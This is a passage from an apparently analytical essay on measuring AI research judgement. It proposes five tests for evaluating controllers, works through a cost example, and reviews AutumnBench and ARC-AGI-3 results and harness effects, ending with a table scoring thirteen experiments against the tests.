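As agents take over more of the coding, the choice of experiments has a larger effect on the pace of research, because computing power is limited. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development. The estimated chance that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that skills their benchmark leaves out, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the ones it measures. If those skills improve more slowly, models could become very efficient at experiments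 while people still decided what the experiments were for.

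## What would count as success

A system with a new way of directing its work may score higher because its judgement improved, or because it used more computation, had more factual knowledge, had been trained on similar problems or was tested on few unusual cases. Five tests separate these explanations. They apply to any controller, meaning whatever determines which steps a system takes, whether a separate model or learned behaviour within one.

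### Five tests

The *equal-cost* test gives the system the same budget with and without the controller, and counts the cost of control as part of the spending. Otherwise, a controller that merely makes the system work longer could pass for one with good judgement. The full cost has three parts:

cost per problem = training cost / number of problems + cost of control + cost of object-level work.

Suppose a controller costs $50,000 to train and 10 cents per problem to run, and it saves 50 cents of object-level work on each problem. The net saving is 40 cents per problem, so the controller recovers its training cost after 125,000 problems.

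The *fixed-solver* test leaves the model that does the object-level work unchanged, so any gain cannot come from added knowledge in the solver. The test must also limit what the controller can send to the solver, because a controller that can write freely could supply the answer. This is why the experiment that borrowed tokens from an RL-trained model could not fully separate control from knowledge. Comparing the controller with one that intervenes equally often but at random helps show whether its choices matter.

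The *new-problems* test uses problems unlike those in training, because a controller may have learned habits that suit only one type of problem. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. An agent built on the model Kimi K3.1 Pro worked through a series of visual puzzles and could keep what it learned. Compared with a copy whose memory had been wiped, it spent 37% less on puzzles it had met before, but no less on new puzzles from the same collection.

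The *larger-problems* test checks whether the gain lasts as problems grow. With three options per step, a fixed tenfold saving allows only 2.1 more steps at any size. A controller that cuts the options from three to two saves more with every step. Its saving is about 11-fold on a six-step problem, so a test at that size could not distinguish the two controllers, but it is more than 3,000-fold at 20 steps.

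The *rare-options* test uses problems whose solution depends on a step the controller usually rejects. If such problems are few, a controller can fail nearly all of them and still raise the average success rate. Measuring success over many attempts reveals the loss, because a system that still considers the unusual step will eventually solve the problem.

### A controller that improves the average

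Suppose that 900 of 1,000 problems are ordinary and the other 100 need an unusual step. Without a controller, an attempt costs 10 cents. It solves an ordinary problem 30% of the time and an unusual one 5% of the time.

A controller adds 2 cents per attempt but skips enough poor options to cut the other costs to 8 cents, so an attempt still costs 10 cents. It now solves an ordinary problem 50% of the time. But the controller nearly always rejects the unusual step, so its success rate on the unusual problems falls to 0.1%.

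| Attempts per problem | Cost | All problems, no controller | All problems, controller | Unusual problems, no controller | Unusual problems, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | 27.5% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | $1 | 91.5% | 90.0% | 40.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | $10 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 99.4% | 9.5% |

With one attempt per problem, the controller easily passes the equal-cost test, solving 175 more problems in every thousand than the system without it, though about five fewer of the unusual ones. At $10 per problem, it still misses about 90 of the 100 unusual problems, while the system without it misses fewer than one. The equal-cost test therefore has to cover several budgets, because a developer who tried only the smallest would not see this failure.

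The controller can still be useful. If the system uses it for only half of its attempts, it solves 91.8% of the problems with ten attempts, more than if it used the controller for all or none of them, and 99.3% with a hundred. All these figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so achieving them in practice would require a reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

### Exploring an unknown world

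A test on new problems needs material that training is unlikely to have covered, such as small invented worlds whose behaviour the system has to work out. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes AutumnBench, a set of 43 worlds drawn on grids. Some resemble arcade games, while others imitate plant growth or the building of sandcastles. A player can press arrow keys, click on a cell, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. The player has no goal or score at this stage and decides when to stop exploring.

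The player then faces one of three tasks in that world:

- **Prediction.** The player watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** One rule changes partway through, and the player must identify when. A late answer earns partial credit, and one that is too early earns nothing.
- **Planning.** The player must bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, without resets.

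Players know the type of task in advance but none of its details, so the value of what they learn from each action during exploration depends on a question they have not seen yet.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and compared them with five reasoning models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score was higher than every model's on all three tasks. But the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts, a choice made because some participants put in little effort. On a problem marked simply right or wrong, this gives humans a perfect score even if only five of the 20 solved it. Each model had a single attempt, so a model with the same 25% chance of success would average 25%. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap, though it is unclear by how much.

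Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to two weaknesses in metacognition. The models chose their experiments poorly, concentrating on clicks and arrow keys rather than resets and waiting. A reset lets a player repeat a sequence with one change, and waiting shows what the world does on its own. The human players reset at least once in every world, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat much of their earlier sequence after a reset. Their similarity score averaged 0.64, where 1 means an identical sequence, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models.

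The models also revised their beliefs poorly. Some recognised that what they saw in the test contradicted a rule they had learned, but applied the rule anyway. Cao and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's uncertainty and its effort.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation, and Warrier and colleagues say that further experiments are needed to establish a cause. Part of the difference in waiting may come from the interface, because the world kept moving on the human players' screens when they did nothing, while a model had to choose to wait.

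They also ranked the models by cost per problem and found no benefit from higher cost in 18 of the 43 worlds. They take this as a sign of limits that scaling will not remove. But the five models differ in much more than computation, so the ranking cannot show how any one of them would perform with more computation.

### ARC-AGI-3

A newer test has had much more attention. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two finished every level without having seen the game before. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private.

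The score measures how efficiently a system explores as well as whether it wins. For each completed level, it is roughly

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²,

where the human figure comes from a middling player among those who finished. If that player needed 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can reason, run programs and simulate moves between turns without lowering its score, so two systems with the same score may cost different amounts to run. The foundation therefore also reports what each run cost.

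At launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were both still below that score. Scores then rose quickly. The July figure below comes from The Decoder, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

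| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. This result makes it hard to maintain that current models choose experiments badly. The AutumnBench diagnosis may still hold for 2025 models, or for questions about parts of a world that a player can ignore and still win.

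Under the standard harness, Astra scored higher and cost less to run when it thought more about each move. It scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run was cheaper because Astra solved the games in fewer actions and so made fewer model calls.

### What the harness contributes

The two columns show scores for the same models under harnesses that retain different information. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so it has to judge early in a game what will matter later. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Part of the gap in scores may therefore reflect poor judgement about what to write down, though nobody has measured how much.

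OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for this second kind of harness in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with it. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, thinks it may be unfair for companies to use different settings, but accepts the practice if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness tailored to the games that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation does not want to measure how much human intelligence went into a harness, so it keeps results from tailored harnesses off its official leaderboard. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system, which it presents as general-purpose, raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%.

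*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines why a specialised harness can beat a general one even when both have the same model, effort setting and information. The specialised harness sorts observations by level and attempt, and has a fixed policy for when to reset. People supplied the judgement about when to reset, an action that the models in AutumnBench neglected.

High scores do not require a learned policy for exploring, either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running for nine hours on a single processor. The agent tests ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then records confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files. One of its submissions switched to an RL-trained model after six hours, but Frieder attributes the result to many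 complementary design and training choices.

A low score can also have more than one explanation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on these games. The foundation disagrees, pointing out that models could solve some of the games from the same input once they had the right strategy. This dispute is a reason to compare controllers on the same model and input before drawing conclusions about judgement from a score.

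### Three standards of success

People who accept all these measurements may still disagree about whether they amount to success, because they want different things from a system.

An employer or research manager would probably be satisfied with a system that matches experts at equal cost, since they must choose between paying a person and paying for a model. Claude Opus 5.5 met this standard on the set problems in TasteVal. On ARC-AGI-3, the answer depends on whether moves or money matter more. Astra used fewer moves than most people, but the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 for a game that the designers intended a person to be able to finish in about 20 minutes. As computing gets cheaper, a system could also meet this standard by searching a great deal with mediocre judgement.

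A developer deciding whether to train a controller or buy more computing power would ask whether a model with the controller beats the same model with more computing power. A researcher who wants to know whether judgement itself has improved would make the same comparison. This is difficult because control tends to move inside the model. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. After that happens, there may be no version of the model with the same knowledge but without the control.

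A mathematician with an open problem has less reason to care where the solution came from, and would count a system as successful if it solved problems previously out of reach. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude. By this standard, AI has already succeeded. As with AlphaProof, though, we can't tell from the finished proof how much was due to judgement and how much to computing power. ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will concentrate on tasks that need new ideas.

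Of the three, only the comparison with a bigger budget tests whether learned judgement takes a system past limits that more computation alone cannot. A solved problem is strong evidence for judgement if the same model, without the learned control, still fails with far more computation. The solver also has to stay fixed, or new knowledge could explain the difference.

### The experiments against the five tests

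The table applies the five tests to the main experiments. "Not tested" includes experiments whose design could not settle the point, and "unclear" means the evidence is mixed or too weak. The equal-cost column does not count training. No experiment passes more than two tests, and none that kept the solver fixed has clearly shown that its gain carries over to new kinds of problem. For each of the tests on new problems, larger problems and rare options, only three of the 13 experiments offer any evidence.

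| Experiment | Equal cost | Fixed solver | New problems | Larger problems | Rare options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODIGY's learned rules | Unclear | Passed | Not tested | Unclear | Not tested |
| Callaway and colleagues' learned weights | Passed | Passed | Not tested | Failed | Not tested |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yue and colleagues' RL-trained models | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Failed |
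| Abdulsalam and colleagues' learned shortcuts | Passed | Failed | Not tested | Passed | Not tested |
| Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid | Not tested | Passed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues' borrowed tokens | Not tested | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested | Passed |
| Cao and colleagues' retries | Passed | Passed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trinity, the trained coordinator | Passed | Passed | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested |
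| Dahal and colleagues' meta-reasoning | Unclear | Passed | Not tested | Not tested | Unclear |
| Tong and colleagues' Scientific Judge | Not tested | Not tested | Passed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on TasteVal | Passed | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Continual-ARC*'s agent with memory | Passed | Unclear | Failed | Not tested | Not tested |
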